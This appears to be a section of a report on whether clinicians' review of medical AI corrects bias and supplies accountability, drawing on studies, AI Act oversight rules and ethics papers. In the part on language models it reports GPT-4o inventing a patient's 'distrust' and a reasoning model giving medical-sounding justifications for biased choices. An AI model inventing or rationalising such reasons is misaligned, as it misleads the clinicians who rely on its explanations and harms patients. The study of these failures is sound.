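A doctor reviewing a language model's recommendation rarely knows whether the case is unfamiliar to the model. Wu and colleagues' result with case variants suggests one possible check, which is to run the case again with an irrelevant detail changed. If the recommendation changes, the doctor has a reason to examine the case more closely. An unchanged recommendation would be less informative, since a model can be consistently wrong. The check would need testing in a clinic before anyone relied on it.

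## Whether reviewers correct a model's bias or pass it on

A model can be wrong more often for one group of patients than for another, even on common conditions that its training data covers well. Supporters of clinical review expect clinicians to notice and correct this. Clinicians can do so only if they can tell that an output is biased and their own judgement is less biased than the model's.

### How bias gets into a model

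Unrepresentative training data is the best-known cause of bias. The rash of Lyme disease usually looks like a red or pink bull's-eye on light skin but can look brown, black or purple on dark skin, as Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024) explain in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*. A classifier trained mostly on light skin may therefore miss it on dark skin. Buyers often can't check for this. *Systematic review of deep learning image analyses for the diagnosis and monitoring of skin disease* found that only 12 of 64 studies reported the participants' ethnicity or skin type.

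Whole countries can be missing from the data too. For *Human-AI Interaction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries*, Baka, Krischer and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 researchers and entrepreneurs who develop medical AI in such countries. The paper reports that models there often rely on data from richer countries and need review by local experts, although many local developers and regulators lack training in AI ethics and governance. Local clinicians may be quite good at spotting this bias, because it affects most of their patients and they would see the same mistake repeatedly.

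Bias can also come from the label, the recorded outcome that developers train a model to predict. Developers may want to predict how ill people will be, but records contain no single measure of illness, so they use a recorded substitute, such as the cost of treatment. If equally ill people in two groups receive different amounts of treatment, a model can predict cost perfectly and still be biased about illness.

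Past discrimination can also bias a model, because medical records show what clinicians did, which may differ from what patients needed. *Artificial intelligence in cardiology* describes a study of 808 women eligible for statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Black women were considerably less likely to report taking them. A model trained on such records to predict who gets a statin would learn to suggest the drug less often for Black women.

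### An algorithm that used cost to measure need

The standard example of a badly chosen label comes from software that US health systems use to select patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra nursing and appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at an academic hospital.

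The hospital's system automatically selected patients whose risk scores were in the top 3 percent. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. If the software had treated equally ill patients equally, the share of Black patients in the selected group would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

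The developers had left race out of the data, but they had trained the software to predict the next year's medical costs. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Among patients in the top 5 percent of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients.

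Doctors had a chance to correct the bias. The system referred every patient who scored above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who saw information from the patient's records and considered whether to enrol them. The researchers compared the patients who enrolled with those whom other rules would have chosen.

| How the programme chooses patients | Share who are Black |
|---|---|
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% |
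| At random among patients with similar risk scores | 18.3% |
| Actual enrolment, after doctors' review | 19.2% |
| Worst predicted health among patients with similar risk scores | 26.9% |
| Worst predicted health among all patients | 29.2% |

If doctors added nothing to the score, they would in effect choose at random among patients with similar scores. Compared with random choice, picking the sickest of those patients would have raised the Black share of those enrolled by 8.6 percentage points. The actual increase was 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. Enrolment also depended on administrative matters, such as which practice a patient attended, so the figures don't measure the doctors' judgement alone. Still, the doctors corrected very little of the bias, even though they had the patients' records.

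The developer reduced the bias much more by changing what the software was trained to predict. It repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the developer trained the software to predict a mix of health and cost, the excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758.

### Why a single case rarely shows the bias

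The doctors in the care-management programme could see how ill a patient was, but they had no information showing that white patients with the same score were healthier. This kind of bias is a difference between groups, and someone who reviews one patient at a time sees too few people to measure it.

Suppose an AI misses 10 percent of cancers in one group of patients and 20 percent in another. A radiologist who reads scans from 20 cancer patients in each group every year would expect two misses in the first group and four in the second. But in about one year out of four, chance would give the first group at least as many misses as the second. A hospital network with 1,000 cancer patients in each group would expect about 100 misses in the first group and 200 in the second, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In practice, the difference is even harder for the radiologist to notice,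 because the misses may come to light months later or in another clinic.

Reviewers may also be unable to see the feature a model uses. Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021), in *Reading Race*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images alone. On chest X-rays, the models separated Black patients from others almost perfectly (AUC 0.95 to 0.99). They also did well on hand X-rays (0.91) and mammograms (0.84). Body mass index and breast density predicted race barely better than guessing, so they did not explain the result. The models could still predict race from cropped and degraded images.

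The researchers then tested whether a model's internal features encode race even when it isn't trained to predict it. They froze a model trained to find disease on chest X-rays and trained only a new final layer to predict race from those features. The AUC was 0.86. The disease model's features therefore contained information about race, although this does not show that the model used it in its diagnoses.

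Banerjee and colleagues conclude that human oversight is of limited use against racial bias in a model. If the model misdiagnosed every Black patient, a radiologist with the same images could not tell, because radiologists know of no sign of race on an X-ray. The paper lists no test of radiologists among its experiments, so the claim rests on general knowledge of the field, though it is reasonable. A radiologist who looked up each patient's race would still see too few patients to find a pattern.

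### Experiments with deliberately biased advice

The largest test of whether clinicians resist a biased model is an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in JAMA in 2023. They gave 457 US hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, with test results and chest X-rays. For each patient, the clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be a cause.

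Each clinician first judged two cases without AI, and their average accuracy was 73 percent. They then judged six more with an AI's predictions, three from a standard model and three from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray the model had relied on.

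| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 |
| Standard AI with heatmap | +4.4 |
| Biased AI | −11.3 |
| Biased AI with heatmap | −9.1 |

The Hospitalist reports that the drop came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed more diseases that patients did not have. The heatmaps recovered about two points of the loss, which could be chance. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the heatmaps obviously wrong and expected clinicians to notice. For the model biased by age, the heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density but did not show why they affected the prediction. Clinicians had to recognise that the highlighted areas were bone, connect low bone density with age, and realise that age was driving the prediction.

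Heatmaps may add little even when the AI is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 percent. When they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was 88.5 percent, which was not a significant further gain.

Jabbour and colleagues ran their experiment as an online survey, whereas clinicians at work can examine the patient or ask a colleague. The researchers also measured overall accuracy rather than the gap between groups of patients. But the drop in accuracy was large enough to take seriously, and it fits the wider evidence on automation bias. Three biased cases were also far too few for anyone to notice a pattern.

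The wording of biased advice can change its effect. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues showed 438 clinicians and 516 other people summaries of eight calls to a fictitious crisis line. Each call was about a man in a mental health emergency. Participants had to send either medical help or the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether the summary described him as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

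Participants who decided without AI treated men alike regardless of race or religion. The researchers gave others advice from a language model they had trained to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the advice was a recommendation, such as to call for police help, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men. At that ratio, clinicians who called the police for 30 percent of white men would call them for about 40 percent of African-American men in the same situation. Clinicians were also more likely to call the police for Muslim men, and their expertise did not significantly reduce the effect of the biased advice.

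When the same biased model merely flagged a call for risk of violence, the differences disappeared. Adam and colleagues argue that a flag leaves people room to use their own judgement. Clinicians still took some notice of flags from an unbiased model. The researchers suggest that clinicians may have ignored the biased flags because the biased model called for the police unreasonably often. If so, a subtler bias might have influenced them.

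Hospitals should be careful about relying on this result. In Jabbour's experiment, the biased AI also rated each disease without telling clinicians what to do, and their accuracy still fell sharply. *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper on AI advice, argues that even purely descriptive information can favour certain goals and values. For example, someone had to decide that the crisis-line software should flag violence and not distress. Replacing recommendations with flags takes little effort and is worth testing, but the model would still be biased.

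### When clinicians have biases of their own

The clinicians in the crisis-line experiment showed no bias before they saw the AI's advice. This may be because the summaries stated race and religion openly, which could have made the clinicians wary of bias. Other experiments have found that clinicians treat some groups of patients differently, so a reviewer may add bias to an output that had none.

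Groh and colleagues tested this with photographs of skin disease. Their participants included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care doctors, who listed up to three possible diagnoses for each image, saw an AI's suggestion and could then update their answer. Before seeing the suggestion, dermatologists listed the right diagnosis in 38 percent of their answers and primary care doctors in 19 percent. Both groups were about four percentage points less accurate on dark skin. When the image showed cutaneous T-cell lymphoma, a rare and potentially fatal cancer, they were also less likely to say they would order a biopsy if the skin was dark.

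The AI was right only 47 percent of the time, but about equally often for all skin tones. With its help, dermatologists' accuracy on their leading diagnosis rose from 27 to 36 percent for the eight main diseases, and primary care doctors' rose from 13 to 22 percent. However, the gap in accuracy between light and dark skin grew by five points for the primary care doctors, but not significantly for dermatologists. About a third of the images showed dark skin, so by a rough calculation the primary care doctors' accuracy rose by 11 points on light skin and 6 on dark.

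An AI that is equally accurate on light and dark skin can still widen the gap in doctors' accuracy, because doctors decide which suggestions to accept. Groh and colleagues think generalists may not know which diseases they can rule out on dark skin, so they are worse at telling the AI's good suggestions from its bad ones. This fits their finding that primary care doctors with mostly white patients were seven points less accurate on dark skin than on light. The study used single photographs, and doctors who could examine a patient would probably do better on all skin tones.

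In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 US doctors watched a video of an actor describing chest pain. The script was the same, but half of the doctors, chosen at random, saw a white man and half saw a Black woman. They answered four questions about the patient's care, saw advice from GPT-4 and could then change their answers. The gap between the two groups stayed about the same.

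Accuracy rose from 47 to 65 percent for the white man and from 63 to 80 percent for the Black woman. The gap was 16 points before the advice and 15 after. It favoured the Black woman, although an earlier study with the same videos had found bias in doctors' judgments. The researchers suggest that participants may have been more careful because a researcher was watching, or that the bias is inconsistent.

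The trial shows that good advice can help doctors treat two patients better without widening the gap in their care. It used one case and 25 doctors per patient, so it could easily have missed a moderate change in that gap. It also can't show whether doctors correct a biased AI, because GPT-4's advice did not depend on the patient's race or sex when the researchers checked.

An AI could also reduce bias by measuring something that doctors overlook. Suppose Black patients with knee osteoarthritis report more pain than white patients, even when radiologists grade their X-rays as equally severe. The extra pain might come from something outside the knee, such as stress, or the grading system might miss damage in the knee.

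A developer could investigate by training a model to predict the patient's reported pain, instead of the radiologist's grade, from the X-ray. If the model's predictions accounted for more of the difference in pain than the grades did, the X-rays would probably contain signs of damage that the grades leave out. The developer would also have to check that the model was not recognising Black patients and predicting more pain for them. A model may be unable to do this, since Banerjee and colleagues mention one designed to predict osteoarthritis severity from knee X-rays that could not identify the patients' race.

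This would be the reverse of the care-management case, in which a poor label made the software biased, because here a better label would avoid a bias in the doctors' own measure. But review could bring that bias back, since a radiologist who saw a high score for a knee that looked fairly healthy by the standard grades might well override it.

### Demographic bias in large language models

Researchers usually test a language model for bias by giving it the same case several times and changing only the patient's race, sex or income. In May 2023, *Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses* tested GPT-4 and Google's Bard this way on 19 published cases. For one case, one of the chatbots suggested coronary artery disease for white men, Black men and white women, but not for Hispanic men, Black women or Hispanic women. Some of these differences may have been random,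 because chatbots can answer the same question differently each time and the researchers kept only the first response to each version.

A patient's demographics still affect the accuracy of newer models. In *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, on 690 medical scenarios designed to provoke failures. On tasks about equity, errors increased by 10 to 20 percent when the researchers changed the patient's demographic details. The researchers all work for John Snow Labs, which sells medical language models, and they give few details of how they calculated this figure.

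GPT-5 scored the answers first, and human reviewers then checked about 10 percent of them. The reviewers found cases in which a model had changed its recommendation for no medical reason after the patient's demographics were changed, including some that the automatic scoring had missed. This is evidence that people can spot bias that an AI reviewer misses. But to recognise a change, the reviewers needed to know what the model had recommended for the other version of the patient, and a doctor on a ward sees only one version.

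In mid-2025, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, asked ten models to sort words such as "reliable" and "non-compliant" between two groups, such as white and Black patients. Scores ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no bias. The average was 0.38 overall and 0.61 for race. GPT-4o scored 0.997 on one test, nearly always giving the good words to white patients and the bad ones to Black patients.

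These scores are weak evidence about medical advice, because the test forced the models to choose and no doctor would ask such a question. In a second task, the models wrote short profiles of two patients and then said which one was more likely to follow treatment. The paper's abstract states that stronger word associations predicted more discriminatory choices, but its results show the opposite. When the researchers compared paired answers from DeepSeek's standard model, the odds ratios were well below 1, meaning the model was less likely to make a discriminatory choice where its word association was stronger. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that obvious bias may trigger the models' safety training while subtler bias does not. In a test more relevant to patients, they changed the demographic labels in real hospital case reports and found that GPT-4o's recommendations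 shifted.

Two corrections reduced bias on the word test. A prompt to be fair and impartial lowered GPT-4o's score by an average of 0.26. Having GPT-4o review the answers of another model, DeepSeek-V3, lowered that model's score by 0.47 and reduced bias in three-quarters of the categories. The researchers did not report trying either correction on clinical decisions. Given the odd relationship between associations and decisions, a hospital shouldn't assume that a fairness prompt makes a model's medical advice fairer.

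Asking a model to reason at length does not solve the problem either. DeepSeek's reasoning model scored 0.32, compared with 0.47 for its standard model, but it sometimes gave medical-sounding justifications for biased choices, such as that a group had historically followed treatment less well. Such justifications could make the bias harder for a doctor to reject. GPT-4o's explanation for one choice was that the Black patient had "expressed distrust", which nothing in the prompt supported. A doctor who knew the patient could catch such an invented fact in a single case.

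Jia and colleagues conclude that clinicians must remain the ultimate safeguard against biased output, but they tested no clinicians. The hospital's software could guard against bias more directly by running each case twice, changing the patient's race or sex the second time, and showing the doctor any difference in the advice. The doctor would then have the comparison that the reviewers in Feier and colleagues' study had. Some differences would be appropriate, since sex matters for many diseases, and the doctor could judge which. This would work for text but not for X-rays, because nobody knows how to change a patient's apparent race in them.

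### Auditing results by group

In an audit by group, a hospital or developer collects the AI's outputs for many past patients, checks them against each patient's actual condition, and compares error rates between groups. This shows patterns that a reviewer can't see in single cases. It can also lead to a correction for every later patient, as the new label did in the care-management software.

An audit can still miss bias if it uses the wrong outcome. Anyone who had checked the care-management software against patients' costs would have concluded it was fair. Obermeyer and colleagues found the bias by comparing the scores with diagnoses, blood tests and blood pressure. Doctors can help because they are more likely than software developers to know that a patient's bills are a poor guide to how ill the patient is.

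Missing data is a more ordinary obstacle. A hospital can't compare groups if it hasn't recorded which patients belong to each, and small groups may have too few patients for a reliable result. Buyers can't count on published figures either. In 2021, Banerjee and colleagues noted that the Food and Drug Administration's public documents on the AI products it had approved did not include results for relevant demographic groups.

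Audits also need to cover the clinicians' final decisions, because review can create a gap that the AI did not have. Suppose an AI is right for 90 percent of patients in each of two groups, and reviewers correct half of its errors in both. If they wrongly override 2 percent of its right answers in one group and 8 percent in the other, accuracy rises to about 93 percent in the first group and falls to about 88 percent in the second. An audit of the AI alone would show no gap, and an audit of overall accuracy after review might show a small improvement.

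An audit takes time and doesn't help the patient whose case is under review today, but its results could make case review more useful. If an audit found that a model missed twice as many cancers in Black women as in white women, the hospital could ask radiologists to recheck Black women's negative results until the developer fixed the model. Radiologists would then know which outputs to doubt and what kind of error to look for, which the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment did not. A trial could test whether these specific warnings work better than the heatmaps did.

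## Why someone must answer for the decision

Unfamiliar cases and bias are reasons to keep a reviewer only if the reviewer decides better than the AI. The argument from accountability doesn't depend on accuracy in this way. Accountability means being the one who must explain a decision and bear its consequences. The argument goes as follows:

1. Patients have a right to someone who can explain a decision, weigh their circumstances and bear the consequences.
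2. Software cannot be that someone.
3. A clinician must therefore own every decision that AI makes or informs.

### A role that does not depend on accuracy

Two doctors, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, defended a version of this argument in an *Annals of Internal Medicine* commentary, described in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026). They accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at diagnosis from written cases and health records. But they argue that deciding what to do about a diagnosis has no single correct answer, because it means choosing which risks a particular patient should take. For example, guidelines might recommend a blood thinner to prevent a stroke in an 88-year-old with an irregular heartbeat. If she has already had a serious bleed and fears another more than a stroke, her doctor may be right not to prescribe it,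 but someone then has to answer for departing from the guideline.

Parsons and Rodman see answering for the decision as the clinician's lasting role, however accurate AI becomes. They argue that a person who will answer for the result weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. A doctor who expects to see the patient again also considers which choices would preserve the relationship if things went badly.

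Their argument supports less review than it may seem to. They hold that a clinician owns a decision only if they still reason about it and have a stake in the outcome. A doctor who approves dozens of outputs between appointments can't reason about most of them, so by this standard they don't own them. The argument requires a doctor to work out with the patient what to do about a finding on a scan, but it gives a radiologist no reason to recheck every flag.

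The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar position in its August 2026 framework, *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*. It lists five lasting responsibilities of physicians: preserving trust through human connection, exercising clinical judgement, leading changes in medical practice, overseeing the responsible use of technology, and advancing the profession. The AMA places accountability under clinical judgement and states, without arguing for it, that technology alone cannot provide it. The AMA also leaves room for delegation, since it wants physicians to help decide which work should stay with them and where human oversight remains essential.

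John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios that physicians have to be in the loop today, Owens reports. He asked whether anyone with chest pain would really want treatment from a language model. Many people would not, but if that is because they doubt the AI's accuracy, they could change their minds as it improves.

### What patients can ask for, and what software can give

Patients need an explanation partly so that they can disagree with the decision. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* holds that patients should be able to find out who answers for an important AI-assisted decision, learn the reasons for it, ask a person to reconsider it and get a remedy for avoidable harm.

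*Artificial intelligence, epistemic authority, and emerging risks in veterinary clinical decision-making* describes a disagreement about how deep the explanation has to go. Chan argues that care may be less respectful if nobody can explain an AI's output to the patient, even when the output is reliable. London maintains that many clinical decisions rest on evidence that something works, without a full account of why. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some 70 years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain, which supports London's view. But a doctor who recommends aspirin can tell a patient why they should take it, what harm it might do and what the alternatives are. Patients can reasonably expect that much explanation of a decision made with AI, and giving it doesn't require anyone to know how the model works inside.

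Language models can already give explanations of this kind, but they may invent the reasons, as GPT-4o did when it claimed that a Black patient had expressed distrust. Weighing a patient's circumstances is harder. *Why care resists coding* argues that medical AI treats a patient's history as data points and does not encounter the patient as a person with a life story and a place in society. This is plainly true of a classifier that sees only an X-ray, but less obviously true of a system that can interview patients and ask what they want.

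Software is least able to meet the requirement to bear consequences. A current model can't lose its licence or reputation, and it doesn't have to face a bereaved family. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but then the developer bears the consequences. The second step of the argument therefore holds, mainly because of this requirement.

### Whether being answerable makes doctors more careful

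Bearing the consequences of a decision could protect patients if it made doctors more careful, as Parsons and Rodman suggest. Liu and Wu tested a related idea on 96 licensed physicians in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* (2026). They diagnosed ten written cases, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and could revise their diagnosis if the AI disagreed.

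The researchers told one group that physicians bore full responsibility for the result, and another that physicians and the AI's developers shared it equally. A third group got reminders of their responsibility whenever they disagreed with the AI. A control group got no such instructions. The last column of the table shows how far the physicians' confidence was from their accuracy, where 0 is a perfect match.

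| What physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses | Mismatch between confidence and accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physicians bear full responsibility | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Physicians and developers share it equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminders when they and the AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made no measurable difference. Those who shared responsibility equally were much worse than the control group at judging their own accuracy. They may also have made more mistakes, though that difference could be due to chance. The reminders improved accuracy by 12.5 percentage points. Physicians who got the reminders and those who shared responsibility equally both changed their answers more often than the control group, so changing more answers does not by itself explain the improvement.

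The experiment had only 24 physicians in each group, so it could have missed a moderate benefit of full responsibility. It also could not reproduce real accountability, because no patient would complain or come to harm. Still, it gives hospitals reason to doubt that doctors will review more carefully just because a policy makes them responsible. Liu and Wu warn that doctors might start to ignore the reminders over time.

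Real consequences may change decisions more, but not always for the better. A doctor who fears blame for a missed cancer can order a biopsy the patient doesn't need.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, before today's medical AI, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, in which nobody answers for a machine's decision. People normally answer for a machine because they know roughly what it will do and can control it. When a machine's behaviour comes from training instead of rules that someone wrote, neither its makers nor its users can fully predict it, so it seems unfair to blame them.

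Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. He imagined a weapon that deliberately kills soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers could not foresee the choice, the commander could not control it, and punishing the machine would be pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

A gap in accountability can open even when a doctor has the final say. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, discuss AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment every four hours. The doctor decides whether to follow each recommendation, but the system has already interpreted the data, so the doctor has less control over the decision and knows less about the grounds for it. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control* adds that doctors in this position may be unable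 to justify a decision to the patient or meet their own professional standards.

But the gap is narrower than Matthias's argument suggests. A hospital can't predict which patients a classifier will misclassify, but it can estimate how many. If it installs a tool knowing that about 95 patients in every 1,000 will get a false alarm, it can fairly be held responsible for that choice, much as it is for using a drug with known side effects. If nobody has measured the error rate, the hospital can fairly be held responsible for that too.

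In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed closing the gap with two conditions for meaningful human control. The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the reasons that matter to the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts. The first Epic sepsis score arguably failed this condition when it responded to doctors' antibiotic orders, because its users wanted warning of infections nobody had yet suspected. The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and recognise their own moral responsibility for its effects.

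Neither condition requires a person to approve each output. A well-tested system that adjusts doses within limits a pharmacist has set could meet both. A system could still fail both when an untrained doctor clicks to approve every output.

### When a signature only moves the blame

Critics of keeping a human in the loop argue that a clinician's approval often shifts the blame without giving anyone more control. In a 2019 paper, Madeleine Clare Elish called the person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, and the nearest human operator of an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and its maker. One of Elish's examples is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots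 suddenly had to fly by hand in confusing conditions. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes.

Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, fear that clinicians will draw liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm, away from AI as a heat sink draws heat away from a machine. In their example, a system recommends that a patient with diabetes start insulin. The doctor may not know that the system is less accurate for some ethnic groups, but may still be held liable for following its recommendation.

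They also worry about what happens to clinicians after a mistake. Doctors involved in a serious error can suffer depression, anxiety and post-traumatic stress, and learning from the error helps some of them recover. If nobody can work out why the AI was wrong, doctors may learn little from the error except to stop using the AI.

*Moving beyond the AI sales pitch* (Habli, Sujan and Lawton, 2024), co-written by two members of the same group, describes the reviewer's dilemma. The reviewer can check everything, which repeats much of the work the AI was supposed to save, or trust the AI and give up some control. The paper points out that clinicians are used to accepting risk, but that accepting it properly requires some understanding and control.

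Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in the BMJ article with the thyroid example that keeping a clinician in the loop shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They note that many general-purpose language models and some risk scores used in emergency departments are unregulated. The doctor may therefore be the last check on a tool that has had few earlier checks.

*Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a Lancet Viewpoint in which Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues go further, calling human oversight more a symbolic reassurance than a real protection. They argue that AI can amplify existing inequalities on a very large scale, that a lone reviewer can overlook harms to people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once, and that clinicians lack the time to question what they see. They consider constant human availability unrealistic in many poorer countries,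 where each clinician has very many patients. They want AI to be one input to a clinical discussion, communities to have the power to suspend harmful systems, and the organisations that design and deploy the tools to bear more of the liability.

"Symbolic" is too strong as a general description. In the deployment that Chen and colleagues cite, clinicians kept 42 percent of the harmful recommendations out of their notes, which is poor for a safety check but better than nothing. The criticism about blame is harder to answer, because it would be unfair to blame clinicians for missing harmful recommendations they had no realistic chance of spotting.

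Someone must still answer for a decision, but these criticisms show that this person should have had enough control to change it. Lawton and colleagues suggest giving doctors that control by changing what the AI produces. The diabetes system could predict the effects of each treatment, such as blood test results or the risk of a heart attack, and leave the choice to the doctor and patient. The doctor would then answer for a decision they had actually made. Someone else would still have to answer for a wrong prediction, which could mislead a careful doctor.

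### Four conditions applied to the thyroid nodule

Van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen try to define when a clinician has enough control by four conditions: knowledge, time, authority and the ability to intervene. According to Duke Health, they want organisations to build in these conditions from the purchase of a system to its retirement, instead of relying on each clinician's vigilance. The endocrinologist who sees a harmless cyst where the AI reports a likely cancer meets some of these conditions but not others.

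The endocrinologist probably doesn't know how often nodules turn out to be cancer when a specialist thinks they are cysts and the tool flags them, which would be the most useful thing to know. Suppose 1 percent of the nodules that this doctor judges to be cysts are in fact cancers. If the tool has 90 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity on such nodules, a flag raises the chance of cancer to about 8 percent. If its specificity is only 50 percent, because it often mistakes cysts for cancers, the chance is below 2 percent. A doctor and patient might well choose differently in the two cases, but they can't work out which applies from a single published specificity figure.

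Time is less of a problem for the examination, because the patient is still there and the doctor can scan the nodule again. But an override also requires paperwork and reassurance, which take time, so a doctor who is running late has a reason to accept the flag.

The endocrinologist has the authority to reject the flag, but doing so is riskier for the doctor than accepting it. If the doctor overrides the tool and the nodule is cancer, the record will show that the AI was right and the doctor ignored it. If the doctor accepts a false alarm, the patient has an unnecessary biopsy and probably nobody will ask why. A hospital could make this fairer by stating in advance that it will support a documented override, even if it turns out to be wrong.

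The endocrinologist can decline this patient's biopsy, ask a colleague or repeat the scan in a few months, but can't stop the tool from flagging similar cysts in other clinics. It is therefore fair to expect the doctor to answer for the biopsy decision, provided the hospital supplies the missing figures, but not for how the tool performs.

### Whether a hospital or developer could answer

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* covers 27 papers on accountability, 13 of which held that the clinician remains responsible. Two discussed how influence over decisions was nevertheless spreading to vendors, developers and the people who design workflows.

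In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, the law professor Nicholson Price (2026) divides the governance of an AI tool by who can do each task. A regulator or national laboratory can check whether the tool works at all, a hospital can check whether it works in that hospital, and the treating clinician can judge whether it suits the patient. According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), Price thinks current oversight relies too much on the clinician.

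Responsibility can be divided in a similar way. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* proposes that developers be responsible for stating the tool's limits and validating its updates, hospitals for testing and monitoring it, and clinicians for interpreting its output for each patient. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also wants to divide liability among physicians, developers and health systems.

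Organisations can bear some consequences better than a doctor can. A hospital can pay compensation, investigate many similar cases and switch the tool off for everyone. But when many parties share responsibility, each may leave the work to the others. In *Beyond the algorithm*, Agyei (2026) calls it an "accountability vacuum" when nobody has clearly assigned these duties or made sure they work in practice. A hospital could reduce this risk by naming one person to answer for each tool.

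Hospitals already do something like this with blood tests. A laboratory's director answers for thousands of results that machines measure and release without anyone approving each one. The director can do so because the laboratory tests the machines regularly and passes unusual results to a person. This example counts against the third step of the argument. Someone has to answer for an AI's decision, but that does not mean a clinician must approve it beforehand.

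A hospital can name someone to answer for an AI's decisions without having that person approve each one. This matters if review makes decisions worse, as Emanuel and colleagues expect in their JAMA essay. Suppose an AI working alone would harm 20 patients in 1,000, and the same AI with a doctor's approval would harm 25. A hospital that required approval only for the sake of accountability would then harm five more patients in every 1,000. Parsons and Rodman could reply that nobody truly owns a decision they didn't think through. That argument is persuasive for the choice about the blood thinner, which depends on what the patient fears most, but much less so for whether a scan shows a bleed.

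### What patients say they want

Patients seem to want a doctor involved. In a World Endoscopy Organization survey covering several continents, 92.3 percent of patients considered an endoscopist's oversight of AI necessary, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*. That figure doesn't show whether they wanted someone to catch errors or to answer for them, or how many would still want oversight if it made the result less accurate.

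Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient-centred medical AI*, argues that patients should be able to know what AI does in their care, refuse or contest it, and reach a person who can reverse its decisions. Yu accepts that emergencies may require exceptions, and that a right to refuse means little if the patient has no reasonable alternative.

Researchers know little about whether patients get help when AI harms them. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a 2026 review, found no study that had evaluated accountability or redress after an AI error.

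*A qualitative interview study investigating patient, health professional, and developer perspectives* found that developers and health professionals mostly favoured sharing responsibility, while patients thought that the health system or their own clinician should make sure an algorithm was safe. But most patients were more concerned with who would help them if a prediction was wrong or caused distress. A clinician could take their call, find out what happened and arrange further treatment without having approved the prediction.

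## What the law asks of the reviewer and who pays for errors

Regulation sets conditions that makers and hospitals must meet when they supply or use an AI tool, such as having someone who can override it. Liability law determines who must compensate a patient harmed by an error. A hospital can meet every regulatory requirement for oversight and still lose a lawsuit, and a doctor can approve outputs for years without looking at them and never face a claim if no patient is harmed.

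### The maker's and the hospital's duties in the EU

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its main duties on the makers and users of systems it classes as high-risk. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

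- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

The maker can build these safeguards into the software, specify measures for the hospital to take, or do both.
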